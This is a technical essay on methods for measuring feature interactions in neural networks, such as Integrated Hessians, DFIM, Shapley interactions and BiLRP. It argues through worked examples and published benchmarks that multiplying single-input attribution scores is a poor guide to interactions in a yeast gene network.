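The correction works very well in some cases and hardly at all in others. Applied in a single step, it raised the Pythia error to 47.5%. It would also do little for a ReLU network, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

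A second-order term that is large relative to the first-order estimate is also a warning sign. Zhang and Wang recommend distrusting an estimate when the ratio of the two is above 0.3, and for the missed attention head it was 1.32. On Pythia-410M, the rule caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad, but false alarms are tolerable if the next step takes little compute.

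The best evidence for screening comes from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), which compared ways of using about 256 exact measurements on a layer of Gemma-2-9B with up to 14,336 neurons. The simplest, measuring the neurons with the largest estimated effects, found nearly all of the ten with the largest true effects. So a rough score followed by direct checks on about 2% of the candidates can work very well.

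Their own method uses part of the measurement budget on a sample from the whole range of estimates, takes the median error in that sample, and corrects all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget on the largest estimates. When they took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings, so errors in the largest estimates are a poor guide to errors in the rest.

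This is a good defence of a screen for single effects, but it doesn't yet cover product scores. Zhang and colleagues measured what each component does by itself, and they recommend combining such estimates with tests of how components work together. Their results don't show that the pairs with the largest products include the pairs with the largest interactions. If two inputs are redundant, both gradients can be zero, in which case the screen will reject the pair however many candidates someone checks.

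The check must also be an intervention on the model, whereas the inositol and salt experiment was done on yeast cells. A proper defence would require computing the four-way difference for perhaps the top 1,000 pairs, and for another 1,000 drawn at random from the rest of the list to estimate how many interactions the screen misses.

### What a pass or a failure permits

Both sides accept that an explanation method should pass the randomization test, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes as a necessary condition for even the simplest method. Yona and Greenfeld, and Binder and colleagues, say explicitly that they don't dispute this. Nobody treats a pass as sufficient, because scores drawn at random would pass easily. Sundararajan and Taly say their own reply doesn't show that the scores are trustworthy.

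Failing a test limits what someone can use the scores for. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails is inadequate for tasks that depend on the model or its training data, such as debugging a model or explaining what it learned. If the yeast list failed a fair test, a biologist could still take ideas for experiments from it. But the list wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned anything about inositol and salt, and it couldn't help explain why the network overestimates the growth of the sickest strains.

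## The case for measuring pairs jointly

Researchers who want to measure pairs jointly object to multiplying two inputs' attribution scores, however good the attributions are. Janizek and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes XOR, meaning that its output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. The output is low when both inputs are off and when both are on, and in each case integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives both inputs a score of 0. When both are on, each cancels the other's effect, which is a large interaction. Multiplying the scores can't reveal it, because they are the same as when both inputs are off.

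### Second derivatives

Multiplying the mixed second derivative by both inputs gives a pairwise version of input-times-gradient:

x_i · x_j · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j

For f = ab, this score is ab, which equals the four-way difference with a baseline of zero. For f = ab² at a = 1 and b = 2, the score is 8 but the four-way difference is 4, because the mixed derivative at the input is twice its average value between zero and the input. Software computes the scores by taking the gradient for one input and differentiating it again with respect to all the others. Each pass gives one input's scores with every other input, so 30 inputs need 30 passes.

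In a ReLU network, the score is almost always zero, because an infinitesimal change doesn't switch any ReLU on or off.

The yeast network is a partial exception, even if all its layers use ReLUs. It multiplies the two genes' embeddings, so the mixed derivative with respect to one fact about each gene can be nonzero. That derivative would reflect the interaction from the multiplication, but not any from ReLUs switching on or off.

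Smooth networks can have the same problem. The XOR network's output is flat around all four input combinations, so its second derivatives there are zero too.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues solve the flatness problem by applying integrated gradients twice. An input's integrated gradients score is itself a function of all the inputs, so one can ask how much input j contributed to the score of input i. For two different inputs, the answer is

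Γ_ij = (x_i - x′_i)(x_j - x′_j) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x - x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

where x′ is the baseline. They call the method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. In effect, it takes a weighted average of the mixed derivative along the line from the baseline to the input. For the XOR network with both inputs on, it gives the pair -5.48 in each order and each input +5.48 with itself. These four numbers sum to zero, the change in output from the baseline.

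The scores have several properties that Janizek and colleagues consider basic requirements:

- All the scores, including each input's score with itself, add up to f(x) - f(x′).
- If an input interacts with nothing, its score with itself equals its integrated gradients score.
- Γ_ij equals Γ_ji.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the method requires a function that is twice differentiable along the path. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with the smooth function SoftPlus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches ReLU as β increases. The network needs no retraining. A smaller β makes the integral easier to approximate but changes the network more. At x = 0, for example, ReLU gives 0 and SoftPlus with β = 10 gives 0.07. A graph network that takes the largest neighbour value also needs a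 smooth replacement for the maximum, which is piecewise linear too.

In one example from the Integrated Hessians paper, two language models classified the sentiment of "this movie was not bad". A transformer correctly classified it as positive, and Integrated Hessians assigned a positive interaction to "not" and "bad". A smaller convolutional network classified it as negative, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". The interactions suggest why only the transformer got the sentence right.

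Janizek and colleagues also tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data with ten features, where the target was a sum of 20 pairwise interactions. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network, and measured how fast its performance fell. Performance fell faster with the Integrated Hessians rankings than with those of any other method except an approximate Shapley index, which took much more computation. They estimated that the Shapley approximation would need 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples with 500 features each.

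The main weakness of Integrated Hessians is that it counts part of an interaction in the inputs' scores with themselves. For f = ab at a = b = 1, all four scores are 0.25, so the method credits half of the output to a and b separately, although neither has any effect alone. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) calls this leakage.

Leakage can also change how pairs rank. ReLU(a + b - 1) has the same four-way difference as ab at a = b = 1, but the pair's two scores add up to about 0.35, compared with 0.5 for ab.

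### Changing one input and rescoring the others

Any attribution method can become a joint measure if the user changes one input and records what happens to the scores of the others. Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, call the result a deep feature interaction map (DFIM). It takes four steps:

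1. Compute the attributions for the original input.
2. Change or remove one feature.
3. Compute the attributions again.
4. Subtract each feature's new score from its old one.

The input-times-gradient score of a estimates how much the output falls when a is removed. Subtracting the score of a with b absent from its score with b present estimates the four-way difference, which measures how much the effect of a depends on b.

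This works for ReLU networks because removing a feature is a large enough change to switch ReLUs on or off. In the earlier example of redundant inputs, 1 - ReLU(1 - a - b) with a = b = 0.8, both scores are 0, but removing b raises the score of a to 0.8. The map therefore gives the pair 0 - 0.8 = -0.8, close to the true four-way difference of -0.6.

Scoring takes one pass for the original input and one more for each feature changed. For a yeast strain with 30 facts about each gene, 31 passes would score all 900 cross-gene pairs, while the four-way differences would need 961 predictions.

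The score for a pair depends on which input the user changes. For the function ab² at a = 1 and b = 2, removing b lowers the score of a by 4, while removing a lowers the score of b by 8. Someone who wants one number per pair has to choose a direction or combine the two.

Greenside and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 random DNA sequences. They inserted the binding patterns of two proteins, ELF1 and SIX5, and trained a network to recognise sequences that contained both. They also inserted the patterns of two other proteins as decoys. The network classified every held-out sequence correctly, and only the ELF1–SIX5 pair had strong interaction scores. Input-times-gradient and DeepLIFT gave the same result. This is good evidence that input-times-gradient can reveal an interaction when used this way, though the test had only one interaction to find.

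Greenside and colleagues warn that any fault in the underlying attribution method carries over to the map, and they recommend comparing several methods. Saturation, for instance, can still cause errors. If three inputs are each enough on its own to keep the output at its maximum, removing one leaves the other two with scores of zero, so the map shows no interaction.

Baniecki and colleagues address this by removing other features as well. They measure how much adding feature j changes the attribution of feature i, and average that change over different sets of remaining features. This would reveal the redundancy among the three inputs, but it requires many more passes. Like DFIM, their approach works with any attribution method.

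### Shapley interactions

When an interaction depends on the other inputs, Shapley interaction values average the pair's four-way difference over all the possible sets of those inputs.

Suppose a model has three inputs and makes these predictions:

| Inputs present | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

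Without c, the four-way difference for a and b is 6 - 2 - 0 + 0 = 4. With c, it is 12 - 2 - 0 + 0 = 10. The Shapley interaction index gives the two cases equal weight, so its value is 7. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the case without c a weight of two thirds, so its value is 6.

The third option, Möbius interactions, assigns each set of inputs the part of the prediction not already assigned to its smaller subsets. For the model here, 2a + 4ab + 6abc, the pair a and b gets 4, and the three inputs together get 6.

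| Measure | a and b | a and c | b and c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-way difference, third input absent | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-way difference, third input present | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley interaction index | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 6 | 2 | 2 |

All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The row with the third input present shows what happens when two facts are removed from an otherwise complete record. The Shapley–Taylor index is better for dividing up the whole prediction, because it splits the three-way effect of 6 equally among the pairs. Its pair values and the 2 that a contributes alone add up to 12.

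Exact Shapley values require a prediction for every subset of the inputs, which is 8 predictions for 3 inputs, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30.

### GraphSHAP-IQ

Most of these predictions can be skipped for graph networks because message passing has a limited reach. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit in an algorithm called GraphSHAP-IQ.

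Suppose a network runs one round of message passing on the earlier four-node graph, with edges A–B, A–C and C–D, and then adds up the nodes' final values. Node A's final value depends on A, B and C, and node C's depends on A, C and D. No node's final value depends on both B and D. Since the prediction is a sum of these values, B and D can't interact, and neither can any larger set that contains both. This leaves 12 of the 16 possible sets to check.

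GraphSHAP-IQ lists every set of nodes that fits within the reach of a single node and runs the model once for each set, with the other nodes masked. It computes the Möbius interactions from these predictions and converts them into whichever Shapley values the user wants. The results are exact. For a molecule with 30 atoms, the algorithm needed 7,693 model calls instead of about 1.07 billion.

The savings depend on the number of rounds and how dense the graph is. Across eight chemical datasets, GraphSHAP-IQ reduced the number of calls by factors of about 100 to about a billion. With one or two rounds, it could handle many graphs of more than 100 nodes in fewer than 100,000 calls. Dense graphs save much less because each node reaches more of the graph.

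GraphSHAP-IQ works with all the popular kinds of message passing, but only if the network then combines the nodes' embeddings with a linear operation, such as a sum or an average, and has a linear output layer. Fumagalli and colleagues also trained a network with a nonlinear output stage. It was about as accurate as a linear one, but it had interactions between nodes too far apart for message passing to connect, which GraphSHAP-IQ would have missed.

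The yeast network breaks these conditions because it multiplies two embeddings and passes the result through a nonlinear layer. This matters because the pairs of interest consist of one fact about each gene, and those facts can interact through the multiplication even if no single embedding depends on both. The graph is also too dense. A gene with 30 facts has about a billion possible sets of facts, before counting anything two steps away.

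Exact values can also show that pairs are the wrong unit. In a molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive Möbius interaction belonged to all six carbon atoms of the ring together. A ranked list of pairs would split this effect among separate pairs.

### Tests with planted interactions

The best test of a joint measure is to plant known interactions in simulated data, train a network, and check whether the measure finds them. Badré and Pan, in *LINA* (2022), used formulas with around ten interacting pairs among 13 or 100 features. Their network design, which makes second derivatives easier to approximate, identified the pairs more precisely than two earlier methods, including neural interaction detection (NID), which detects interactions by finding inputs with large weights into the same unit.

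Van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues (2025) report the most informative test in *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks*. They studied SNPs, positions in the genome where people differ by a single letter. In a visible neural network, biological knowledge determines the connections, so each SNP feeds into a unit for its gene. They compared three ways of finding interacting SNPs in the trained networks: NID, DFIM with DeepLIFT, and PathExplain, a version of Integrated Hessians that averages over several baselines.

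Van Hilten and colleagues first used a simulator called GAMETES to generate data in which two SNPs affect disease only in combination. The datasets had 3,000 or 12,000 people and 25 to 1,000 SNPs. They tested the methods on the 142 of 280 simulations in which the networks predicted disease better than chance. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when the true pair ranks above all the others.

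| Method | All 142 simulations | Networks with a prediction AUC of at least 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DFIM | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| PathExplain | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| NID | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The prediction AUC is the chance that the network gives a random patient a higher risk than a random healthy person, so 0.6 is only modestly better than guessing. The joint measures still found the planted pair almost every time at an AUC of 0.6. Most failures probably came from networks that had not learned the interaction.

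A second simulator, EpiGEN, produced more realistic data, and most of its datasets also had SNPs with separate effects. NID was the best of the three methods in most of these simulations. Detection was worse than in the GAMETES data at the same prediction accuracy, because a network can predict well from separate effects without learning the interaction. The yeast network may also predict well without having learned the interactions.

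All the methods also had trouble with interactions that require two copies of both variants. The GAMETES networks predicted much worse when the interacting SNPs were in different genes, probably because their design made such pairs hard to learn. The yeast network is better designed for cross-gene pairs because it combines the two genes' embeddings directly.

Methods that don't use neural networks often did better. On GAMETES, the statistical method MB-MDR beat the network-based methods in most simulations. On EpiGEN, an interaction score from LightGBM's decision trees did best overall. A biologist who only wants to find interactions in data may not need a neural network.

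*A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (Jabeen and Ben-Hur, 2026) gives DFIM a harder test, with 40, 60 or 80 planted pairs of interacting DNA patterns. It compares DFIM with scores from the network's attention layer, which assigns a weight to each pair of positions in the sequence. DFIM was less accurate than attention when training had pushed most attention weights toward zero. It was also more than 100 times slower on a deeper network. The deeper network classified sequences better than a shallow one, but its attention scores identified the planted pairs slightly less well.

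### Interactions in human disease

Van Hilten and colleagues also applied the methods to data from 66,280 people, about half of whom had inflammatory bowel disease. The network used 38,825 SNPs and reached an AUC of 0.79 on test data. They took the top 100 pairs from each of seven rankings, six from the neural networks and one from LightGBM, and tested each pair with a logistic regression that included an interaction term, using only people who were not in the network's training set.

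Seven pairs were significant after correction for multiple tests. That is much better evidence than a plausible-looking list of pairs, because the test was separate from the network and used new data. But the seven came from as many as 700 candidates, and the study had no comparison group of randomly chosen pairs, so it doesn't show how much the rankings improved the chance of finding a significant pair.

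The lists were also concentrated in the same way as the yeast list. One SNP appeared in all top 100 pairs from one PathExplain ranking, and another appeared in 99 of the top 100 from one DFIM ranking. Measuring pairs jointly therefore doesn't guarantee a varied list of candidates.

Mastropietro, Markopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A novel explainable deep-learning approach for network analysis of epistatic interactions*, apply a similar idea to blood pressure. Their framework, EpiDetect, trains neural network classifiers on genetic data and uses a new algorithm, EpiCID, to find interacting SNPs. It then joins these SNPs into a network and looks for the most central ones. They report that EpiCID outperformed established methods, and that the genes it identified belong to both known and new biological pathways. Finding known pathways is weak evidence for the interactions, because SNPs with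 strong separate effects would also point to those pathways.

Another approach is to build the interaction into the model. *D-LIM* (Wang, Allauzen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each gene affects fitness through its own molecular trait, and that these traits combine nonlinearly. If the model predicts well, the researcher can examine the fitted traits directly. Poor predictions show that the assumption was too simple, a test that a list of scores for an unrestricted network doesn't provide.

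### Objections to joint measures

Cost is the most obvious objection. For all the pairs among 30 inputs, the methods need roughly this many predictions or gradient passes:

| Method | Passes for one example |
| --- | --- |
| Product of input-times-gradient scores | 1 |
| Mixed derivative at the input | 30 |
| DFIM | 31 |
| Four-way difference with the other inputs present | 466 |
| Integrated Hessians with 100 points on the path | 3,000 |
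| Exact Shapley interactions | about 1.07 billion |

At this size, only exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute. Checking every pair is much harder with genome-wide data. *Using machine learning to predict and analyze complex trait diseases* points out that millions of SNPs make more than 10¹² possible pairs. At a million pairs per second, checking them all for one person would take over 11 days.

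Researchers usually narrow the search for interactions. Van Hilten and colleagues ran two joint measures, DFIM and PathExplain, only on the 100 SNPs with the largest individual scores, so the choice of pairs still depended on single-input attributions. *H-Sets* (2026) looks for interacting groups of pixels in images. It uses second derivatives only to detect the groups, then scores them with a gradient-path method.

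Joint measures also depend on the baseline. For ReLU(a + b - 1) at a = b = 1, the four-way difference is 1 with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. With a baseline of 0.5, it is 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = 0, so the interaction disappears. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that different definitions of a missing feature lead to different Shapley explanations.

Even with the same baseline, the methods disagree. Baniecki and colleagues compare them on a + ab². At a = 1 and b = 2, with a baseline of zero, the interaction is:

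| Method | Score for the pair |
| --- | --- |
| Shapley–Taylor index (here the four-way difference) | 4 |
| Mixed derivative times both inputs | 8 |
| Integrated Hessians, both orders added | 1.8 |
| Change in the score of a when b is removed | 4 |
| Change in the score of b when a is removed | 8 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the Shapley–Taylor index as a sampling approximation of Integrated Hessians, but in this example the two differ by more than a factor of two. All the methods detect an interaction here, so the disagreement matters more for ranking pairs than for deciding whether a pair interacts.

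Methods for finding interactions directly in genetic data disagree too. *Turning heterogeneity of statistical epistasis networks to an advantage* compares ten of them and finds that neural network weights and LightGBM were among the methods that differed most from the rest. Some of the disagreement comes from filtering, since methods that discard different SNPs at the start can't return the same pairs.

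The remaining objection is that removing inputs can create examples unlike anything in the training data, and a network's predictions for these may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. GraphSHAP-IQ replaces a masked atom's features with the average over the molecule, which doesn't describe any real atom. Deleting the atoms is no better, because graph networks perform poorly on isolated fragments. When Greenside and colleagues remove a whole DNA pattern, they replace each letter with a blend of all four.

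This problem is milder for a knowledge graph, because real records are incomplete. A yeast gene with one fact missing looks much like other genes in the database, but a gene with only one of its 30 facts left may not. Shapley values rely on many such stripped-down records. The four-way difference, computed with all the other facts present, removes at most one fact from each gene, so it is more trustworthy for the yeast network. It also takes less computation.

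## Whether a product of scores tracks an interaction

The product of two single-input scores might not measure an interaction, even if both scores are correct. Much of this question can be settled with algebra. Some results below are credited to a named paper. The other derivations and examples are original, and a reader can check them by hand.

### Four small models

Take two traits, a and b, that are both present, so a = b = 1. Zero means that a trait is absent.

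| Prediction | Score of a | Score of b | Product score | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a + 3b | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| -2ab | -2 | -2 | 4 | -2 |
| a + b - ab | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product gives the right answer only for ab. It is largest for 2a + 3b, where the traits don't interact at all. In -2ab, the traits lower the prediction only in combination, but the product is positive because both scores are negative. For c·ab, the interaction is c and the product is c², so an interaction 10 times as strong gives a product 100 times as large. In a + b - ab, either trait is enough, so both scores are 0 and the product misses the redundancy.

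The gradient isn't to blame for any of these errors. In all four models, each score is exactly how much the prediction would fall without that trait. More generally, any prediction from two present-or-absent traits has the form αa + βb + γab plus a constant, where γ is the interaction. If the scores are the exact effects of removing each trait, the product is

(α + γ)(β + γ) = αβ + γ(α + β) + γ²

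The αβ term, the product of the two separate effects, doesn't depend on the interaction, and it dominates when those effects are large. Suppose two facts each lower predicted growth by 0.2 and don't interact, so the product of their scores is 0.04. Two other facts each lower growth by 0.05 alone and by a further 0.05 when they occur together, so each has a score of -0.1 and the product is 0.01. The pair that doesn't interact has four times the product of the pair that does, and a more faithful attribution method wouldn't fix this.

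### A model that multiplies two embeddings

The yeast network multiplies the two genes' embeddings, so it ought to suit product scores better than most models do. Consider a simplified version in which the prediction is a weighted sum over the coordinates of the embeddings:

y = Σ_m w_m u_m v_m

Here u is the first gene's embedding and v is the second's. Suppose that each trait simply adds a fixed list of numbers to its gene's embedding. Trait i of the first gene adds p_im to u_m, and trait j of the second gene adds q_jm to v_m. Then:

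- the interaction is Σ_m w_m p_im q_jm
- the product score is (Σ_m w_m p_im v_m) · (Σ_m w_m q_jm u_m)

The interaction is a sum of products, while the product score is a product of sums.

With one coordinate, the product score is (w p v)(w q u). This rearranges to (w p q)(w u v), which is the interaction times y. For a single pair of genes with a positive prediction, product scores therefore put the pairs of traits in the right order and give them the right signs. Fitness is never negative, so y should nearly always be positive.

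This success is of limited use to a biologist. Suppose normal growth is 1, and the model predicts 0.9 from a fact about one gene, 0.8 from a fact about the other, and their product, 0.72, from both. The interaction is 0.72 - 0.9 - 0.8 + 1 = 0.02. The scores are -0.08 and -0.18, and their product is 0.0144, which is 0.02 × 0.72 as expected. Geneticists would say that these two facts don't interact, though, because they commonly expect the effects of two unrelated deletions to multiply.

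The ranking can fail completely when embeddings have two coordinates. Suppose each gene has two traits, one that adds (1, 0) to its embedding and one that adds (0, 1), and both weights are 1. Then both genes have the embedding (1, 1), the prediction is 2, and every trait scores 1.

| Trait of gene 1 | Trait of gene 2 | Interaction | Product score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
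| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Only traits that use the same coordinate interact, but the product scores are all equal.

They can also be misleading. Keep the first gene's traits and let the second gene's traits add (0, 3) and (3, -1).

| Trait of gene 1 | Trait of gene 2 | Interaction | Product score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | 9 |
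| (1, 0) | (3, -1) | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | (3, -1) | -1 | 4 |

The pair at the top of the list is the only one that doesn't interact.

In this model, a trait's score is the total of its interactions with all of the other gene's traits. In the last example, the first gene's (1, 0) trait has interactions of 0 and 3, so its score is 3. Multiplying two such totals is like estimating how many people in a town are both left-handed and red-haired from separate counts of left-handed people and red-haired people. The estimate is good if the two characteristics are unrelated, but it can't show that they are related.

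### The same traits in every row

The product scores for one pair of genes form a table, with a row for each trait of the first gene and a column for each trait of the second. Every row is a multiple of every other row whose trait has a nonzero score, so the table has rank one. The second gene's highest-scoring trait has the largest product in every row where the first gene's trait has a positive score, and the smallest in every row where that score is negative. With 30 traits per gene, 60 scores determine all 900 products.

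A real table of interactions can have a rank as high as the number of coordinates or the number of traits, whichever is smaller. The yeast network's gene embeddings have 128 coordinates, so even the simplified model could represent any 30-by-30 table. But a table of score products for one pair of genes has rank at most one. Adding up tables from many pairs of genes can raise the rank of the total, but each table in the sum still has this limit. A trait with a large score therefore tends to rank highly with every partner, whether or not it interacts with any of them, which could explain why bleomycin and inositol appear so often in the yeast list.

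Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, found a similar limit in CLIP, a model that compares an image's embedding with a caption's. They joined four photographs into one image, wrote captions that named up to four of the objects, and measured how well each explanation method connected words to the right photographs, a test on which guessing would score 0.25.

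| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-ECLIP (single-input scores) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (single-input scores) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With four objects, the gradient-based Grad-ECLIP was barely better than guessing. Baniecki and colleagues didn't test products of single-input scores. But such products couldn't have connected different words to different photographs, because they would rank the parts of the image in the same order for every word with a positive score.

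### A nonlinear output stage

The real yeast network doesn't simply add up the products of coordinates. It passes them through a layer of 64 units, which makes the prediction a nonlinear function h of the products u_m v_m. For small changes, the interaction becomes

Σ_m h_m p_im q_jm + Σ_m Σ_n h_mn (p_im v_m)(q_jn u_n)

where h_m is the slope of h in coordinate m, and h_mn is how fast that slope changes as coordinate n changes.

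The first part is the earlier formula with the slope h_m in place of the fixed weight w_m. The slopes can differ between strains, so the same two traits can interact strongly in one strain and hardly at all in another. With ReLU units, the second part is zero almost everywhere, so the formula leaves out any interaction that comes from a unit switching on or off.

One kind of nonlinearity favours product scores. Suppose a model adds up the effects of all the traits to get a total S, then bends it with a smooth curve, y = g(S). The mixed derivative for two traits is the curvature g″(S) times the product of their effects on S. Each trait's score is its effect times the slope g′(S), so

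mixed derivative = product score × g″(S) / g′(S)²

The last factor is the same for every pair of traits in the strain. Ranking the pairs by the product therefore gives the right order if the curve bends upward and the reverse order if it bends downward. A growth model might well behave this way, because its predictions have to flatten out as growth approaches zero. But these interactions come from the curve that all the traits share and would arise between any two traits that affect growth, so they give a biologist no reason to expect a specific connection between inositol and salt.

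### Multiplying first, then adding

The two-coordinate failures have a direct repair: score the traits separately for each coordinate of the embedding, multiply the scores within each coordinate, and add up the results. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed this idea for networks that measure the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their embeddings. With input-times-gradient, the score for input i of one example and input j of the other is

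Σ_m (x_i · ∂φ_m(x)/∂x_i) · (x′_j · ∂φ_m(x′)/∂x′_j)

where φ_m is coordinate m of the embedding. In the first two-coordinate example, this gives 1 for the pairs that share a coordinate and 0 for the others, which is correct.

Eberle and colleagues call this method Hessian × Product and show that its score for a pair of inputs equals the mixed derivative times both inputs. In networks without biases, the scores for all pairs add up to the similarity. But they warn that the method inherits the noise of gradients in deep networks. Their method, BiLRP, keeps the same arithmetic but replaces input-times-gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, using a setting that gives extra weight to positive contributions. BiLRP reduces to Hessian × Product when that setting is zero.

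One test used a network trained to count the matching digits in two sequences of six, where the correct pairs are known. Multiplying the inputs alone did not distinguish matching digits from others. Hessian × Product did much better but wrongly gave some pairs negative scores, and BiLRP removed most of these errors.

In a harder test, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024, *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*) trained a language model to count the nouns that two sentences share. They then used cosine similarity to compare each method's scores with the true matches, where 1 means perfect agreement.

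| Method | Agreement with true matches |
| --- | --- |
| BiLRP | 0.81 |
| Multiplying the word embeddings | 0.67 |
| Hessian × Product | 0.62 |

Hessian × Product did slightly worse than multiplying the word embeddings, which doesn't use the gradient. So multiplying before adding fixes the algebra, but the single-coordinate scores still have to be good.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, start instead from the four-way difference between two whole inputs and their baselines. To split it into pair scores, they average each coordinate's gradients along the path from the baseline, as integrated gradients does, then multiply and add. The pair scores sum to the four-way difference, apart from a numerical error that shrinks with more steps. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes this method and BiLRP as two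 ways of filling in the same pair of tables before multiplying them.

They found that 38% of the pair scores at one late layer of a sentence model were negative. The largest 5% of scores summed to 77% of the prediction on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. To bring the standard deviation below 5 points, they had to include at least 78% of the pairs. The top few pairs may therefore explain little about a particular prediction, even if every pair score is right.

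In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024), Moeller, Tilli and colleagues extended the method to models with two different encoders. For each object named in a caption, they checked whether the highest-scoring part of the image lay inside a box that people had drawn around the object. It did in 79% of cases, compared with 38% when the scores came from multiplying the two encoders' internal representations. Agreement with human boxes partly measures plausibility, but the method also did better in a deletion test. Removing the parts of the image it ranked highest reduced the similarity faster than removing random parts, while the ranking from multiplied representations did no better than random. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies the method to CLIP, on the grounds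 that ordinary integrated gradients can't handle a similarity that arises from interactions between two inputs.

These methods need the two encoders to be independent and the output to be a dot product. The yeast network roughly meets the first condition but fails the second because its output stage is nonlinear. Weighting each coordinate by its slope h_m in the strain being studied would still capture the first part of the formula for a nonlinear output.

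Vasileiou and Eberle needed about two minutes to explain one pair of sentences because every coordinate of each embedding takes its own backward pass. For the yeast network, the repair could still take less computation than the original scores. The graph has about 7,300 genes, so 128 passes per gene make about 930,000 passes, and a programmer could reuse the results for every strain. Product scores take a separate pass through the whole network for each of the 10 million strains.

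### Adding up over many gene pairs

The yeast ranking adds up product scores over millions of strains, and a sum can behave differently from the scores for one strain. The average of a product has two parts:

average of (s · t) = (average of s) · (average of t) + covariance of s and t

Here s and t are the two traits' scores. If both traits usually lower growth, the first part is positive whether or not they interact, and it grows with every strain that contains the pair. Pairs of common traits with consistent separate effects therefore rise to the top of the ranking. Subtracting the first part would remove the false positive for 2a + 3b, where the scores are always 2 and 3, but it would also remove the real interaction in -2ab, where both scores are always -2 when the traits are present.

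Averaged products of gradients can legitimately be used to find the directions in which a function varies. *TrIM* (2024) does this with a table of them called the expected gradient outer product. For 2a + 3b, the entry for a and b is 6, which correctly reflects that the function changes fastest when a and b rise in the ratio 2 to 3. If the yeast scores are edge scores, every input is 1 and the published totals are sums of the same kind of product. The totals are better evidence of which facts matter to the network than of which facts interact.

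Products with opposite signs also cancel in the sum. Vasileiou and Eberle showed the positive and negative contributions separately when they added up BiLRP scores over 1,379 sentence pairs, and the yeast ranking could easily be presented the same way.

The sum also gives strains the wrong weights. If the output stage is twice as steep in one strain as in another, both scores double and the product quadruples, while the interaction only doubles. Even in the favourable one-coordinate model, the product multiplies each interaction by the predicted growth. Suppose two traits have an interaction of 0.1 in a healthy strain with growth of 1, and -0.5 in a sick strain with growth of 0.1. The interactions sum to -0.4, but the products are 0.1 and -0.05, which sum to 0.05. The sum therefore gives very little weight to the sickest strains, where a harmful combination would show most clearly.

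Errors in the two scores compound, so if both are 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Random errors may not average out, because both scores come from the same backward pass and can be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true scores are always zero and each has a typical error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the sum of the products over 10,000 strains will typically be about 0.01 from zero. If their correlation is 0.5, the sum will be about 0.5.

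### Removing edges to check the top pairs

These arguments show that product scores can fail, but not how often they fail in a particular network. Product scores could still be a good screen if the strongest interactions in trained networks usually involve inputs with strong separate effects. Other researchers rely on a similar assumption. To save computation, Baniecki and colleagues suggest keeping the 72 inputs with the largest single scores and measuring the interaction in each of their 2,556 pairs. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) also uses single scores to choose candidate pairs of words and image patches. Both groups then measure the interactions instead of multiplying the scores.

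The yeast list could get the same treatment:

1. Take the top 1,000 pairs of facts, and sample up to 200 strains that contain each pair.
2. For each strain, predict growth with both facts, without the first, without the second, and without either.
3. Compute the four-way difference and average it over the strains, keeping a count of positive and negative values.

That takes at most 800,000 predictions, less than a tenth of the number needed to make the list. A programmer can again reuse most of the embeddings from strain to strain. Baniecki and colleagues used the same shortcut with CLIP. They encoded the altered images and captions separately, then scored every combination, which made the model's part of the computation more than 20 times faster.

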